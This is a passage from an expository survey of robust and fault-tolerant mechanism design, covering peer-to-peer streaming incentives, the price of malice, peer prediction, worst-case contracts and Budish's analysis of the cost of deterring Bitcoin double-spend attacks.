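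The most effective remedies make viewers more generous than their interests require. BAR Gossip also lets a viewer offer up to two new pieces, hoping to get useful older ones back, though she may get junk. Raising that limit to ten increases the share the attacker needs from 22% to 40%, or from 4% to 15% if the attacker can send pieces without waiting for a trading turn. But rational viewers may refuse to take part if they receive too much junk. A milder change is for each viewer to give one more piece than she gets in a trade. Combined with raising the limit on offers to four, this increases the required share by almost half for an attacker who waits for trading turns. Kash and colleagues rely here on some viewers being obedient, which the BAR model calls altruists and the backup service did not need.

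The attack also works in systems where people earn virtual money by helping one another. Someone who already has plenty of money has no reason to work, so an attacker can overpay the only member with a rare skill until she stops offering it. Kash and colleagues compare this to companies that put particular lawyers on retainer so that others can't hire them.

### Gains too small to pursue

An exact equilibrium leaves a designer little freedom, because participants might exploit any choice she gives them. For example, BAR Gossip made viewers send garbage data to equalise their bandwidth use, and it did not let anyone join during a broadcast. *FlightPath*, by Li, Clement and colleagues, gave up exactness to avoid such restrictions. Its streaming system is a 1/10-Nash equilibrium, meaning no viewer can raise her payoff by more than 10% by departing from the protocol.

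Trading partners exchange encrypted pieces, then signed promises that the contents are genuine, and finally the keys. A viewer must therefore upload nearly everything she owes before she can watch anything, so withholding the key at the end saves her almost no uploading. A false promise is signed evidence of cheating, and the penalty is permanent expulsion.

The 10% tolerance lets viewers choose among several partners, avoid unhelpful ones and accept slightly unequal trades. In experiments with over 500 viewers, 98% received every packet of an hour-long video, and nobody missed as much as six seconds. The system still worked well when 10% of viewers were malicious, or when more than 30% of the audience changed every minute.

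The size of a possible gain depends on how much people value the video. Li and colleagues suggest measuring a viewer's payoff as

(1 − j)β − wκ

Here β is the value of an uninterrupted stream, j is the average number of interruptions per minute, w is the upload bandwidth the viewer uses, and κ is the cost per unit of that bandwidth. A perfect freeloader would get all of β. If an honest viewer's stream is uninterrupted and worth at least eleven times her upload cost, even perfect freeloading would raise her payoff by at most 10%. The trading rules matter for viewers who value the stream less.

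Li and colleagues argue that a gain of up to 10% is not worth writing a new program or risking the installation of one that may be faulty or malicious. This seems right for an isolated viewer, but only one person has to write the program before everyone can copy it. Users of the file-sharing network KaZaA, for example, could download KaZaA Lite, a modified version that exaggerated how much they had contributed. If cheating becomes that easy, people may do it for gains well under 10%.

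### When each player hardly matters

In some games, having many players is enough to keep the gains from deviating small. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, use an example from the pandemic. Each person gets a fixed payoff, say 0.4, from staying at home, or 1 − p from going out, where p is the share of the others who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 0.6, so the two options have the same expected payoff.

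With 1,001 people, each of the others can change p by at most 1/1,000. If a hundred of them behave arbitrarily, the payoff from going out changes by at most 0.1, and the payoff from staying at home does not change. Therefore, nobody can gain more than 0.1 by abandoning her equilibrium strategy.

Let d be the most that one player's action can change another player's payoff. When t players are faulty, each side of the equilibrium inequality changes by at most td, so a deviation gains at most 2td. If d shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of players, t can be a fixed share of n without this bound growing. The faulty players can also lower any other player's payoff by at most td.

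Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, proved two results of this kind. Gradwohl and Kalai state them for equilibria in which no player can gain more than a small fixed amount ε, whatever t others do:

| Condition on the game | Which equilibria tolerate faults | Number of faults t |
|---|---|---|
| One player has little effect on another's payoff | All Nash equilibria | At least a fixed share of n |
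| Anonymous: payoffs depend on how many others take each action, not on who they are | At least one | At least a fixed multiple of √n |

The second bound is much weaker for large groups, because √n is 100 when n is 10,000. It may also apply only to an equilibrium nobody wants. The bargaining game is anonymous, but the first result does not cover it because one departure lowers the payoff of each player who stays by 2, however large the group. The second result holds for this game because everyone going home is an equilibrium that tolerates faults, which does not help a designer who wanted people to stay.

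A large population does not help either when people affect only a few neighbours. If each person in the pandemic example cared about only two friends, one friend's mistake could change that person's payoff by a half, even in a city of a million.

### The price of malice

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer use the spread of computer viruses to study how much damage malicious players do when nobody can exclude them. Each computer's owner either installs protection or risks infection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads from neighbour to neighbour through all the unprotected computers it can reach.

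Suppose eleven computers form a row, protection costs 10, and an infection costs 44. A computer in an unbroken run of k unprotected ones will catch the virus with probability k/11, so its owner's expected loss is 4k. She will accept a run of two, where she expects to lose 8, but not a run of three, where she expects to lose 12. In the table, P marks a protected computer and a dash an unprotected one, and the totals assume that nobody lies about having protection.

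| Owners | An arrangement | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, suspecting nobody | – – P – – P – – P – – | 94 |
| Cautious, fearing one liar | – P P – P P – P P – P | 86 |
| Cautious, fearing two liars | P P P P P P P P P P P | 110 |
| Acting for the group | – P – P – P – P – P – | 74 |

The first three arrangements are equilibria for the owners described. Suppose the middle owner in the first arrangement is malicious and only pretends to have protection. Her unprotected computer joins two runs of two into a run of five, so the expected loss of each of the four owners in those runs rises from 8 to 20. The total cost to the other ten owners rises from 84 to 132.

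Moscibroda and colleagues call this kind of ratio the price of malice. It is the ordinary players' costs when malicious players are present, divided by their costs when every player is selfish. Here it is 132/84, or about 1.57.

The ratio can also be below 1. Selfish owners install too little protection because they ignore its benefit to their neighbours, but they install more if they fear that one owner is lying. In the second arrangement, a liar who pretends to have protection exposes only one neighbour to a longer run, and the other ten owners' costs total 80, less than the 84 when everyone was honest and unafraid. Moscibroda and colleagues likewise found that malicious players can improve matters when the selfish players are highly risk-averse. However, if owners fear two liars, they all install protection, which costs them more than selfishness alone did.

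A low price of malice is also not very reassuring if the system already performs badly when everyone is selfish. The price of anarchy measures that problem as the cost of the worst selfish equilibrium divided by the lowest cost the group could achieve. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2025) notes that the price of anarchy in this game can grow in proportion to n. If no computer has more than Δ neighbours, it grows no faster than √(nΔ), and some networks reach that rate. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows that, in its model of network defence, a designer who chooses a suitable network can remove the inefficiency of leaving defence to individuals, even with malicious nodes present.

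The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which includes the second-price auction as a special case, has no such protection against malice. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss her report causes the others. If Cleo bids 100 for an object worth 5 to her and 10 to Ana, she wins it, and the object creates half the value it would have created for Ana. If it were worth only 0.01 to Cleo, it would create a thousandth of its value to Ana, so no fixed ratio limits the damage. Cleo pays 10, the object's value to Ana, but the money goes to the seller.

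*Adversarial Behavior in Network Games* (2015) extends the analysis of this loss of efficiency to divisible resources, such as bandwidth, and derives the mechanism's price of malice. It proposes charging different users different prices as a countermeasure. A measure based on total value still leaves out some harm. Ben's spiteful bid of 9.90 took most of Ana's gain, but she still got the object, so total value stayed the same.

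### Comparing reports

Designers can also add a separate defence to a mechanism that already gives people a reason to be honest. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, do this for verifiers, who check other people's computations on a blockchain. If the checks deter all cheating, a verifier never finds anything wrong and does better to report "valid" without looking. Once every verifier does that, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that when valid work always passes and checking costs something, no reward system can make it an equilibrium for everyone to always be honest.

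They hide harmless markers in some of the computations so that careful verifiers have something to find. Because no trusted party knows the right answer, the mechanism pays each verifier based on how her report compares with everyone else's, a method economists call peer prediction.

Suppose that half the computations contain a marker, a verifier who checks always finds it, and checking costs 1. Each verifier's report is compared with every other verifier's. She scores 4 for each match and −10 for each mismatch, and her pay is the average score. If the others are honest, checking and reporting honestly earns her 4 − 1 = 3. Guessing matches half the time and earns −3 on average. Lying after checking earns −10 − 1 = −11.

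Now let some of the 100 other verifiers be rogue, meaning that they report whatever they like. Scores lie between −10 and 10, so one rogue can change her average by at most 20/100, or 0.2. Her margin of 3 therefore absorbs up to 15 rogues before honesty might stop being her best choice. In general, if honesty earns at least δ, every other fixed strategy loses at least δ, and scores stay between −N and N, the mechanism tolerates

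(δ / 2N)(n − 1)

rogue verifiers. This is a constant share of the group, 15% in the example. The same margin also has to cover errors in the assumed frequency of markers, so a designer who has guessed that frequency badly can tolerate fewer rogues.

The result holds only if most verifiers are already honest. In the example, if they all report "no marker" without looking, each earns 4, more than the 3 for honest work, and anyone who checks and reports a marker loses 11. This is a bad equilibrium like the one in Carroll's reporting scheme. Zhao and colleagues cover colluders who pool only their earnings. Colluders who also pool their observations may gain by agreeing on a report. The paper leaves to future work how to turn the reports into a decision, so its theorem establishes incentive robustness but not outcome robustness.

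### Auditing reports

*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) adds an audit that limits how far a malicious report can move the outcome. A planner wants to set subsidies for several kinds of research, but she does not know the firms' technologies or how the firms influence one another. In each round, she picks a firm at random, follows random chains of its connections to other firms, and adjusts the subsidies slightly based on the firms' reports.

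The planner uses a different defence against each kind of firm. She charges profit-maximising firms a payment similar to the one in the Clarke–Groves mechanism. She sends firms that fear the unknown several descriptions of the network, only one of them genuine, so that they cannot tell whether exaggerating would help or hurt them.

To handle malicious firms, the planner uses the firms at the ends of the random chains as an audit committee. Every firm's research spending at the initial subsidies is public, and it depends on the firm's own technology and its neighbours'. Each auditor uses its own technology to estimate the neighbours' part, then compares the rest with the polled firm's report. A single estimate is very noisy, so the planner averages B of them and rejects the report if the average mismatch exceeds a threshold.

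A malicious firm can still tell a lie small enough to pass the audit. With B auditors per round, the largest lie likely to pass is proportional to 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many auditors. If α is the size of each subsidy adjustment, the remaining error per round is proportional to α/√B, compared with α² under the defences against strategic firms. The planner can tolerate errors of about α^(3/2) per round without learning more slowly. Ignoring constants, keeping the error within that limit when α is 0.01 would take about a hundred auditors per round.

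The proof assumes that there is no collusion and that the auditors report correctly. Zhang and colleagues also consider having all of a firm's direct neighbours audit it, which would catch every lie if there were no noise. They prefer random committees because a firm that always faces the same auditors can more easily make a deal with them.

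## Mechanisms robust to what the designer does not know

The safety margin in Zhao and colleagues' payment scheme protected it against rogue verifiers and against small errors in the designer's estimate of how often markers appear. When economists call a mechanism robust, they usually mean that it can withstand the designer's misjudgments. In the research that Carroll surveys, the designer cannot put probabilities on some of what she doesn't know, such as how common each type is, what the players believe about one another, or what actions they can take. The players are normally still assumed to be rational. Carroll mentions Eliaz's faulty players only briefly, among several unusual models of behaviour.

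### An auction that depends on beliefs

Carroll describes an auction that works perfectly if the seller's assumptions are right. Two buyers have values between 0 and 1. With probability one half their values are identical, and otherwise they are independent. Each buyer knows only her own value. The higher bidder wins and pays her bid, which would normally tempt her to bid less than her value. To prevent this, the seller makes each buyer accept a side bet that pays her 1 if the two bids match and costs her 1 if they differ.

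An honest buyer wins the bet half the time and breaks even on average, so she is willing to take part. A buyer who lowers her bid cannot match the other bid, so she loses the bet, which costs her more than she could save on the price. The seller therefore collects the full value of the object to the higher bidder.

But if a buyer thinks the chance of identical values is 40%, the bet costs her 0.2 on average, so she stays away. The auction also fails if buyers dislike risk or have learned something about each other's values. Carroll notes that the economists who discovered such schemes used them to comment on how theorists build models, and did not recommend them.

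In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), Bergemann and Morris trace their research to Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theorists assumed too much to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bergemann and Morris wanted to state these assumptions openly and then weaken them, to find out whether simpler mechanisms would turn out to be best.

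### Honesty under every belief

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve if players may hold any beliefs about one another's types, about those beliefs, and so on. They found that for a choice rule that selects a single outcome for each combination of types, honesty is an equilibrium under all such beliefs exactly when it is an ex post equilibrium.

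If honesty is best against every combination of the others' types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player gives those combinations. The converse also holds, because a player might be certain that the others have one particular combination of types, so honesty must be best against each combination to be best under every belief. When each player's value depends only on her own information, this condition is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Many designers had assumed that they should insist on dominant strategies, and the theorem gives them a reason to do so.

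The equivalence can fail when the rule accepts several outcomes. Carroll adapts an example from Bergemann and Morris with six outcomes and two players, each of whom has two possible types. The table gives their payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana, type 1** | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ana, type 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ben, type 1** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
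| **Ben, type 2** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If Ana is type 1, the designer accepts a or b when Ben is type 1, and d or e when he is type 2. If Ana is type 2, the designer accepts only c when Ben is type 1, and only f when he is type 2.

No mechanism in which agents only report their types can make honesty a dominant strategy here. Ana can always get 0 by pretending to be type 2, so when she reports type 1, the mechanism must choose outcome a if Ben reports type 1 and outcome e if he reports type 2. But if Ben is type 1 and expects Ana to report type 1, he gets 1 by being honest and 2 by lying.

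The designer can succeed by letting Ana choose one of the pairs a/d, b/e and c/f, and then letting Ben choose an outcome from that pair. In every pair, Ben prefers the first outcome if he is type 1 and the second if he is type 2. Ana chooses c/f if she is type 2. If she is type 1, she chooses a/d when she thinks Ben is probably type 1, and b/e when she thinks he is probably type 2. The result is acceptable whatever she believes, although her best choice depends on her beliefs.

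Carroll points out that ex post incentive compatibility still requires the designer to know exactly how each player's information affects everyone's payoffs, which is rarely realistic when one player's information matters to another. Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that in a broad class of settings where signals have several dimensions, only trivial mechanisms satisfy the condition.

### When only the truth survives

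A mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have bad equilibria. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) asked when *all* rational play produces the right outcome. They assumed only that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge, not that the players reach an equilibrium. To find out what such players might report, one deletes every report that could not be a best reply to any belief about the others, then every report that could not be a best reply to any belief about the remaining reports, and so on. The reports that survive are called rationalizable.

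One of their examples is an auction in which each of n bidders receives a signal θᵢ, and the good is worth

vᵢ = θᵢ + γ × (the sum of the other bidders' signals)

to bidder i. The number γ measures how much the others' information matters to her. The highest report wins, and the winner pays the highest rival report plus γ times the sum of all rival reports.

Suppose γ is 0.5, Ana's signal is 10 and Ben's is 4. The good is worth 12 to Ana and 9 to Ben. If both report honestly, Ana wins, pays 4 + 2 = 6 and gains 6. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium here whatever γ is, for the same reason as in the oil companies' auction, which had the same form with every amount doubled.

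Ana could have reported any number above 4 with the same result, so this auction gives her no reason to prefer the exact truth. Bergemann and Morris fix this with a small change. With a small probability, the mechanism ignores the ranking and runs a lottery in which a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to her report, and it adjusts the payments to match. Every change in a report then has some effect, and the exact truth is strictly best against honest rivals. A bidder who expects the others to misreport does best to report

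θᵢ + γ × (the sum of the others' true signals − the sum of their reports)

The mechanism uses the reports to estimate what the good is worth to Ana, and she changes her own report to correct the estimate. If she expects Ben to exaggerate by 2, she understates her signal by 1.

Suppose all signals and reports lie between 0 and 10, so no report can be wrong by more than 10. With two bidders and γ = 0.5, a rational bidder's report can be wrong by at most 5. If she also knows that her rival is rational, her maximum error falls to 2.5, and if she knows that her rival knows she is rational, it falls to 1.25. After ten steps of this reasoning the maximum error is below 0.01, and in the limit only truthful reports remain.

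With n bidders, each step multiplies the largest possible error by γ(n − 1). The errors shrink to nothing if

γ < 1/(n − 1)

When γ is 0.5, this holds for two bidders but not for three. When γ is 0.1, it holds for up to ten.

Bergemann and Morris call the general version of this condition the contraction property. It requires that, for any set of lies the players might be telling, at least one player has a lie that she would want to move closer to the truth, whatever the others' signals and reports. The property can hold even when the players' weights differ. Suppose Ana and Ben share a project. Ben's signal has a weight of 2 in Ana's value, and Ana's has a weight of 0.4 in Ben's. Ana's error can be at most twice Ben's, and Ben's at most 0.4 times Ana's, so every two steps multiply the largest possible errors by 0.8, and they still shrink to zero.

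If γ is at least 1/(n − 1), a more complicated mechanism does not help. With three bidders and γ = 0.5, for example, each bidder might be convinced that both rivals' signals equal 10 minus her own. A bidder with a signal of 2 then values the good at 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10, and a bidder with a signal of 9 values it at 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10. Every type expects the same value and so has the same preferences over anything the mechanism could offer, which means the designer cannot rely on them to behave differently. With only two bidders and the same γ, no such beliefs exist, because moving Ana's signal from 0 to 10 raises her value by 10 and a change in Ben's signal can offset at most 5 of that.

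This differs from the theory of Maskin and Eliaz, in which elaborate mechanisms achieve things that simple ones cannot. Those mechanisms exploit what the players know about one another, and here the designer cannot count on any such knowledge. (Bergemann and Morris also exclude integer games by limiting the messages that players can send.)

People with identical interests fail the test as well, because γ is then 1. Suppose two colleagues both want a budget to match the sum of their signals. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium, but if each thinks the other will exaggerate by 2, each will rationally understate by 2, and the total will be 4 too low.

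The impossibility proof relies on rather strange beliefs. A company with a poor survey reading would normally expect its rivals' readings of the same oilfield to be poor too, but the three bidders in the proof believe the opposite. A higher γ may be enough for a designer who can safely rule out such beliefs.

### One faulty bidder

Now suppose that Ben, whose signal is 4, reports 9. A rational Ben would do this only if he thought that Ana had a signal of 10 and would report 0. But a rational Ana with a signal of 10 never reports less than 5, however much she expects Ben to exaggerate. The second step of the deletion process therefore removes Ben's report of 9, although a faulty Ben can still send it.

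Ana honestly reports 10 and wins. She pays 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5 for a good worth 12 to her, so she loses 1.5. Like the oil company whose rival exaggerated its reading, she regrets telling the truth. The auction satisfies Bergemann and Morris's conditions (ignoring the small lottery, which would hardly change the figures), but it fails Eliaz's condition with one faulty player.

In the ordinary second-price auction, Ana would have paid 9 for something worth 10 and had no regrets. Here Ben's report also affects the price through what it appears to reveal about the good. If he reports r, Ana wins and regrets it whenever r is below 10 but above

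(10 + 4γ) / (1 + γ)

This covers every report between 8 and 10 when γ = 0.5, only those above about 9.45 when γ = 0.1, and none when γ = 0.

Ben's false report leaves the good with the person who values it most, and only Ana's incentive to report truthfully fails. Cleo's bid of 100 had the opposite effect. If Ana's signal had been 7, Ben's report would also have misallocated the good, because he would have won it when it was worth 7.5 to him and 9 to her.

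Rational players who know about possible faults will adjust their reports. Weak links between the players' values (a low γ) limit these adjustments but do not eliminate them. Suppose there are three bidders, γ is 0.3, and one bidder may be wrong by up to 10. The largest error e that the rational bidders can make then satisfies e = 0.3 × (10 + e), so e is about 4.3. With γ = 0.05, e is about 0.5.

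### Worst case first, then the designer's own model

A designer who has no probabilities to work with can compare mechanisms by their worst cases. Carroll applies this to a manager who pays a worker a share of output but does not know everything the worker could do. Suppose she knows only that he can produce 100 at a personal cost of 10. If she pays him half of what he produces, this option is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to him. He will choose another option only if it is worth at least 40 to him, so he must produce at least 80, and she keeps at least 40. A bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more guarantees her much less, because he might have an effortless way to produce exactly 60, which would leave her with 10. Carroll proved that a contract paying a fixed share of output always gives the best guarantee. In this example the best share is about 32%, which guarantees the manager about 47.

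Several mechanisms often tie for the best worst-case performance. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) have the designer first shortlist the mechanisms with the best worst-case performance across all the models that she or her superiors consider possible. She then picks the one that does best on average under the model she believes. One reason to choose this way is that a sceptical authority has to approve the contract. Oil and gas contracts, for example, may have to remain viable under conservative price assumptions.

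In their setting, a buyer purchases some quantity from a single seller, and only the seller knows her cost per unit. Suppose the q-th unit is worth about 10 − q to the buyer. The designer believes the unit cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 5. Under every mechanism in the table, the seller does best to report her cost truthfully.

| Mechanism | Quantity at costs of 2, 3.5 and 5 | Buyer's worst case | Average under the designer's model |
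|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the designer's model | 8, 5, 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Always buy 5 units at 5 each | 5, 5, 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Worst case first, then the model | 8, 5, 5 | 12.5 | 13.25 |

The first mechanism buys little from high-cost sellers, because a low-cost seller would otherwise demand a lot of money not to imitate them. This makes sense if high-cost sellers are as rare as the designer thinks. But if the cost turns out to be 5, the buyer gets only 2 units and a net benefit of 8, when he could have had 12.5.

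The other two mechanisms both guarantee 12.5, the most any mechanism can, so both are on the shortlist. Of the two, the last performs better under the designer's model, so the designer chooses it. It adds a minimum quantity to the first mechanism, equal to the quantity that would be efficient for the seller with the highest possible cost. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding this minimum is the general solution when the designer is unsure only about costs. When the buyer's benefit is also uncertain, the solution may instead be to buy less from sellers with intermediate costs.

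The worst case here ranges over models, and incentive compatibility is a constraint throughout. In this simple example, though, the guarantee also covers a seller who misreports her cost by mistake. Her report alone determines the quantity and the payment, which in turn determine the buyer's net benefit, so no report can leave him with less than 12.5. The guarantee does not cover a seller who takes the payment and delivers nothing.

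How a mechanism performs outside the worst case can also matter a great deal. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, study a seller who keeps the buyer's bid as a deposit, later observes what the good was worth to the buyer, and returns some of the money if the bid was honest. They find two mechanisms with the same worst-case guarantee, one of which can earn more whenever the worst case does not occur. They also compare this second mechanism with one tailored to a uniform distribution of values, gradually mixing the worst-case distribution into the true one. The tailored mechanism earns more at first, but the robust one overtakes it once the worst-case distribution makes up about a third of the mixture.

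### Trading the guarantee for good advice

Mishra and colleagues' designer uses her own model only to choose among mechanisms that already have the best guarantee. She might prefer a weaker guarantee if it gave her a better result when her information is right. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) calculate this tradeoff for a machine learning problem.

Their motivating example is a retailer such as Zara, whose store managers report how much demand they expect. Managers want stock for their own shops, and there is evidence that they have inflated their reports when a popular item was scarce. Suppose the company must choose one number that is as close as possible, on average, to the managers' data points, while each manager wants it close to her own. Head office also has an estimate of the best number, which may be badly wrong.

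Without the estimate, the company can replace each manager's data with the median of that data and then take the median of the results. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but the average distance can be up to three times the minimum, and no deterministic strategy-proof rule has a better worst case. Suppose just over half the managers each have just over half their data at 1, and all the other data are at 0. The rule chooses 1, although only about a quarter of the data are there, so the average distance is about 3/4, while choosing 0 would make it about 1/4.

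Balkanski and Zhu add copies of head office's estimate before taking the final median. The copies act like the fixed ballots in Moulin's theorem, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The designer controls the number of copies by choosing a number γ between 0 and 2, which is unrelated to the γ in the auction. A lower γ means that she trusts the estimate more. The average distance is at most 1 + γ times the minimum if the estimate is right, and at most 1 + 4/γ times however wrong it is.

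| γ | Copies of the advice, as a share of the data | Limit if the advice is right | Limit if the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 33% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 | 41 |

The row for γ = 1 shows where the limits come from. There is one copy of the advice for every three data points, so two out of every four points are enough to decide the final median. If the advice is wrong, it can still decide the median when managers holding only a third of the data are on its side. As little as half of their data, or a sixth of the total, may be near the advice. The average distance can then be 5/6 when 1/6 was possible, a ratio of 5. If the advice is right, managers holding two-thirds of the data must oppose it to move the result. At least half of their data, or a third of the total, must then be on their side, so the ratio is at most (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

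Balkanski and Zhu also prove that when there are many participants, no deterministic strategy-proof rule can achieve a noticeably better tradeoff between benefiting from correct advice and limiting the harm from wrong advice. The tradeoff is far worse for some other problems, such as when the company must choose among three or more ways of sorting items into two classes. In that case, if a deterministic rule makes good use of correct advice, wrong advice can do unlimited harm.

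These limits cover bad advice from head office, but they assume that the managers respond to their incentives. They do not cover a manager who misreports by mistake, although the final median restricts her report's influence.

### The cheapest payments leave no room for error

A designer who misjudges the participants can remove their incentive to be honest as well as worsen the outcome. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two people label photographs as cats or tigers. The two animals are equally common, each labeller is right 90% of the time, and looking at a photograph carefully costs a labeller 0.1. The designer uses peer prediction, as Zhao and colleagues did, paying each labeller R if their labels agree and charging each of them R if they don't.

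If both look and report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A labeller who guesses without looking agrees with an honest colleague half the time and earns nothing on average. If each labeller is right with probability a, honest work earns an average of

R × (2a − 1)²

before the cost of looking. With a = 0.9 this is 0.64R, so the cheapest scheme that makes looking worthwhile sets R at 5/32, or about 0.16. Honest work then earns exactly 0.1.

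Suppose the designer has overestimated the labellers and they are right only 80% of the time. Honest work now earns 0.36 × 5/32, or about 0.056, which is less than the cost of looking, so they have no reason to do it. If R is 1, honest work earns 0.36, and it still pays as long as their accuracy is at least about 66%. Han and colleagues describe the extra payment as insurance. At 90% accuracy, it raises what the designer pays each labeller per photograph from 0.1 to 0.64. A designer who only needs honest work to pay at accuracies down to 80% could set R at 0.28 and pay about 0.18 at 90% accuracy.

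A larger R also protects against some faulty labellers. Suppose each labeller's colleague is picked at random from a large pool, and a share m of the pool reports the opposite of what they see. At 90% accuracy, honest work earns 0.64R × (1 − 2m). With R = 1, honest work remains worthwhile until m reaches about 42%. With R = 5/32, even one such person in the pool brings the pay for honest work below its cost.

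Han and colleagues reduce the expense by learning about the labellers over time. Their mechanism first buys the right answers for some tasks and pays labellers for matching them. It then switches to comparing labels, with generous safety margins that shrink as its estimates improve. Over T tasks, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the overpayment per task falls towards zero. This assumes that the labellers' accuracy stays the same and that each labeller cares only about the current task. A labeller who thought ahead might change her reports to influence later payments.

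### The case against so much caution

Carroll defends worst-case design against the common objection that hardly anyone makes decisions by considering only the worst that could happen. He replies that hardly anyone assigns a probability to everything and maximises an average either. Real decisions lie somewhere between these extremes and are hard to model, but we can learn from both extremes. He adds that a worst-case criterion can be a way to identify what is special about a mechanism, even if it doesn't describe how anyone thinks. His theorem may help to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed share of output, even if the people who write them have never calculated a guarantee.

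This answers the complaint that worst-case models are unrealistic, but a designer who intends to *use* such a mechanism also needs to know what the caution costs, which varies widely. In the procurement example, the minimum quantity lowered the buyer's average benefit by about 5% and raised his worst-case benefit by more than half. In the labelling example, setting R at 1 multiplied the wage bill by more than six.

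Planning for the worst case sometimes gives no guidance. If a seller knows only that a buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is a value of 0, and every price earns nothing. Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag instead had the seller minimise her greatest possible regret, the difference between what she earns and what she could have earned if she had known the value. With a price of 0.9, she could lose a sale worth almost 0.9, and with a price of 0.1, she could sell for 0.9 too little. A price of 0.5 limits her regret to 0.5, and choosing the price at random can lower her expected regret further.

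The designer can also guard only against models close to her own. In an example Carroll takes from Kristóf Madarász and Andrea Prat, a seller thinks that a buyer's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Her best price is 2, which earns 1.33 on average. If the middle value is actually 1.99, a buyer with that value won't buy, and the seller's average profit falls to 0.67. A price of 1.95 would earn 1.30 in either case, so protecting herself against an error of up to 0.05 costs her about 0.03.

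## Paying every day to deter a one-off attack

An employer can prevent a treasurer from stealing a pension fund by not giving her sole control of it. Bitcoin has no such safeguard, because anyone with enough money can buy control of it for a few hours. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto designed this digital currency in 2008 to work without banks or governments, and the people who keep its accounts can join or leave at any time without giving their names. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2025) calculates the cost of deterring a single large attack on such a system.

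### How miners earn money and how a majority can steal it

Computers called miners compete to add the next block of one or two thousand payments to Bitcoin's record. Each miner guesses numbers until one of them, combined with the block's contents, passes a test that almost every number fails. Bitcoin's software adjusts the test's difficulty so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner receives new coins and the users' fees, together worth about $250,000 per block in the early 2020s. Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. If two chains conflict, miners follow the longer one.

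An attacker with more computing power than all the other miners combined can exploit this last rule. She sends coins to an exchange and waits an hour or so until it hands over dollars. Meanwhile, she secretly builds a chain in which the same coins go to another of her accounts. Once her chain is longer, she publishes it, the other miners switch to it, and the payment to the exchange disappears. This lets her spend her own coins twice, but not other people's, because that would take their digital signatures.

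### Three equations

Suppose that one unit of computing power costs c to run for the time it takes to add a block, that N units are running, and that each block pays a reward of p. The owner of one unit wins a share 1/N of the blocks, so she earns p/N per block on average. If this is more than c, newcomers join, and if it is less, some miners leave. The number of units settles where

Nc = p

With a reward of $250,000, miners together spend about $250,000 every ten minutes, or $36 million a day.

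Now suppose an outsider rents A times as much computing power as the honest miners have, with A greater than 1, and uses it for the time it takes them to add T blocks. This costs her ATNc. Write m for AT, which measures her effort in blocks' worth of honest mining. If a successful attack is worth V to her, it does not pay as long as

mNc > V

The honest miners' spending, Nc, appears in both conditions. Replacing it with p gives

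p > V/m

The reward is a flow cost that Bitcoin's users bear for every block, whether or not anybody attacks, whereas an attacker needs to collect V only once. Users pay the reward partly in fees and partly through new coins, which dilute the value of existing ones.

If an attack takes ten blocks' worth of effort, a reward of $250,000 per block deters any attack worth less than $2.5 million. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, the reward would have to be $100 million per block. That is $14.4 billion a day, or about $5.3 trillion a year.

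Budish estimates m with a formula for the race between the two chains, which he checked by simulation. In his base case, the attacker spreads her payments over one hour and her victims wait another hour before handing anything over, so the honest miners add twelve blocks before she can publish. Her cheapest attack uses 59% of the total computing power and costs as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks. An attack with 51% would cost almost three times as much because she would catch up very slowly, and with far more than half she would pay for blocks she did not need. The reward for each block must therefore be at least 5% of V. A reward of $250,000 deters attacks worth up to $5 million.

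| Time before the attacker can publish | Reward needed per block | Yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.55% of V | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours (base case) | 5% of V | $2.6 trillion |
| 1 day | 0.57% of V | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 0.09% of V | $48 billion |

In the base case, deterring a $40 billion attack would cost as much each year as the whole world produced in 2023.

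Longer waits make attacks more expensive, but shoppers and shopkeepers will not wait a week for a payment. One proposal is to use the blockchain only for occasional large payments, with long waits, and to settle small ones elsewhere. Budish finds this promising, though the small payments would then depend on some other source of trust. If small payments stay on the blockchain, everybody pays for protection against the largest theft. With 2,000 payments in a block, deterring a $1 billion attack in the base case costs $25,000 per payment, regardless of the payment's size.

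The cost of security also rises in proportion to V, which is unusual in computing. Encrypting a file takes a moment, but breaking the encryption by brute force would take longer than the age of the universe. The defender has no such advantage here, as Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, complained in 2016.

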